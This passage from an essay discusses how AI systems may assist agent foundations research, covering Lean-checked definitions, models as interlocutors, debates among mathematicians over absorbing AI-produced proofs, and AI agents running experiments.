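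Agent foundations has no standard definition of an agent, and finding one is a large part of the work. Its researchers also don't know in advance which theorems about agents ought to be true, so a successful proof is much weaker evidence that the definitions are right than it is in the classification. Suppose a theorem says that any two agents that meet five conditions can translate each other's concepts. If the conditions contradict one another, no agent meets them, and the theorem is true but useless. Lean would still accept it, as it would a theorem whose conditions hold for thermostats but not for minds.

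Theorists can guard against the first mistake by asking an AI system for an example that meets all five conditions and having Lean check it. They can also write tests that a good definition should pass, as the Yang–Mills committee did. A definition of an agent might have to include a chess program and exclude a rock. AI systems can carry out many such tests with little effort, but somebody has to decide the right answers, and theorists disagree about those, as MacAskill and the defenders of functional decision theory did over the bomb example.

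### Talking over unfinished ideas

Earlier in 2026, Wentworth and Lorell described how much language models helped them. Lorell tried to hand something to a model about once a day. They said the models were best at finding known facts, very often wrote useful code, and occasionally completed a proof that was technically dense but conceptually simple. The models were almost always useless for anything new, producing sentences that sounded relevant but made no sense. When someone later asked about newer models, the answer was that they were clearly better at what earlier ones already did fairly well, and that it was too soon to say more. The person who asked had noticed no significant difference on new ideas but had not tested the models much.

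These are a few people's impressions, and they predate OpenAI's release in October. Theorists outside OpenAI could not have tried the model behind that release. The model's results show that AI systems can do far more than fill in simple proofs. But mathematicians had already stated the problems it solved, whereas Wentworth and Lorell need help deciding which concept to define.

The result about the zeta function suggests how the two abilities might be related. According to Leech and colleagues, the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Wentworth and Lorell's models also succeeded by combining known facts, though at a much lower level. Many new concepts may also come from unexpected combinations, so models could become good at conceptual work by getting better at what they already do. There is little evidence so far that they have done so in agent foundations.

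A model can still be useful as a listener. Altair finds gaps in ideas by explaining them to other people, and a theorist with no suitable colleague can explain an idea to a model at any hour. However, the model has to detect the gap, and a fluent but meaningless reply may hide it. Consulting the same model ten times also does not replace consulting ten independent critics, because the copies have the same training and can all miss the same flaw, much as the Italian geometers did.

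### Taking up the results

*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) contains a declaration by 25 Fields medallists, including Maynard and Scholze. They accept that AI can solve major problems but argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. After a human mathematician solves a famous problem, others spend years discussing and simplifying the proof until it can go into a textbook. The medallists believe that ideas from AI will never fully become part of mathematics unless people are willing to discuss and simplify them in the same way. They also point out that supervisors often choose problems to develop a student's skills, and that this purpose is lost if a model solves the problem first.

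Thurston's early theorems drove people away from the study of foliations, and an AI system could do the same in many subjects at once. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) describes most of the ordinary written explanations in OpenAI's release as impenetrable. It also says there is little doubt that an earlier OpenAI proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, is correct, although its written version is mostly incomprehensible.

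Formal code can be just as hard to reuse. In February 2026, the company Math, Inc. used AI to formalise results about packing spheres in higher dimensions that another team was already working on. The original team found that cleaning up the generated code wasn't worth the effort and started again, still with plenty of help from AI. But Avigad and colleagues praise OpenAI's work on the unit distance conjecture in geometry and Anthropic's on the zeros of the zeta function, both of which improved understanding and led to further research by other mathematicians. The quality of the explanation seems to matter more than whether a person had the idea.

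In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicts that the medallists' objections will not age well. Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that the standard of understanding has always changed. For example, the original proof of the classification of finite simple groups fills thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. Nguyen thinks it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret what an AI system produces. This is a fair reply to the charge that AI is bad for mathematics, but it implies that absorbing AI results still requires a community.

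OpenAI seems to accept this too, since it has promised to fund workshops and conferences on understanding major AI results. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, reports that mathematicians who advise the company called the October release "the beginning, not the completion". AI may therefore mean that fewer people are needed to prove theorems but more are needed to understand them.

How much this matters for agent foundations depends on what the field produces. If a theorem guaranteed that a design was safe, engineers could use it without understanding the proof, as long as they understood the statement. A theory of what agents are, however, is meant to change how people think about the systems they build, so people would have to understand it. AI systems could continue such a theory after its last human researcher stopped, by reading the old papers and building on them. In OpenAI's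 release, four other papers already cite the one on the zeta function. But someone would still have to want the theory continued, and a funder who had lost confidence in it, as MIRI did, would have little reason to pay for the computing.

### Running experiments

AI may also reduce the number of people an experimental field needs. If models can choose interpretability experiments well, a small group could avoid many of the failed training runs that make experiments expensive. AI agents could also take over much of the engineering. In the earlier example of a laboratory that needs six people to keep its instrument running, agents that did four of those jobs would lower the minimum for producing any results from seven people to three. The laboratory would still need the instrument, just as an interpretability group would still need chips and access to the models themselves, however well it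 chose its experiments.

Theorists may gain even more from this help, because many have never had anyone to run experiments for them. Wentworth and Lorell found that a coding agent could quickly write simple tests of their ideas, though it had mediocre taste and they did not trust it to work unsupervised. A pair of theorists with such an agent could look for natural latents in real networks without hiring an engineer. This would begin to answer the complaint that agent foundations lacks experiments, if the tests measure what the theory is about.

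Some of the work AI systems would do in place of colleagues would be hard to check. The proof checker Lean can detect a bad proof, but it cannot show whether a model that reports finding no counterexample searched properly. This is especially a problem for a small field, which may have nobody else to repeat the search.
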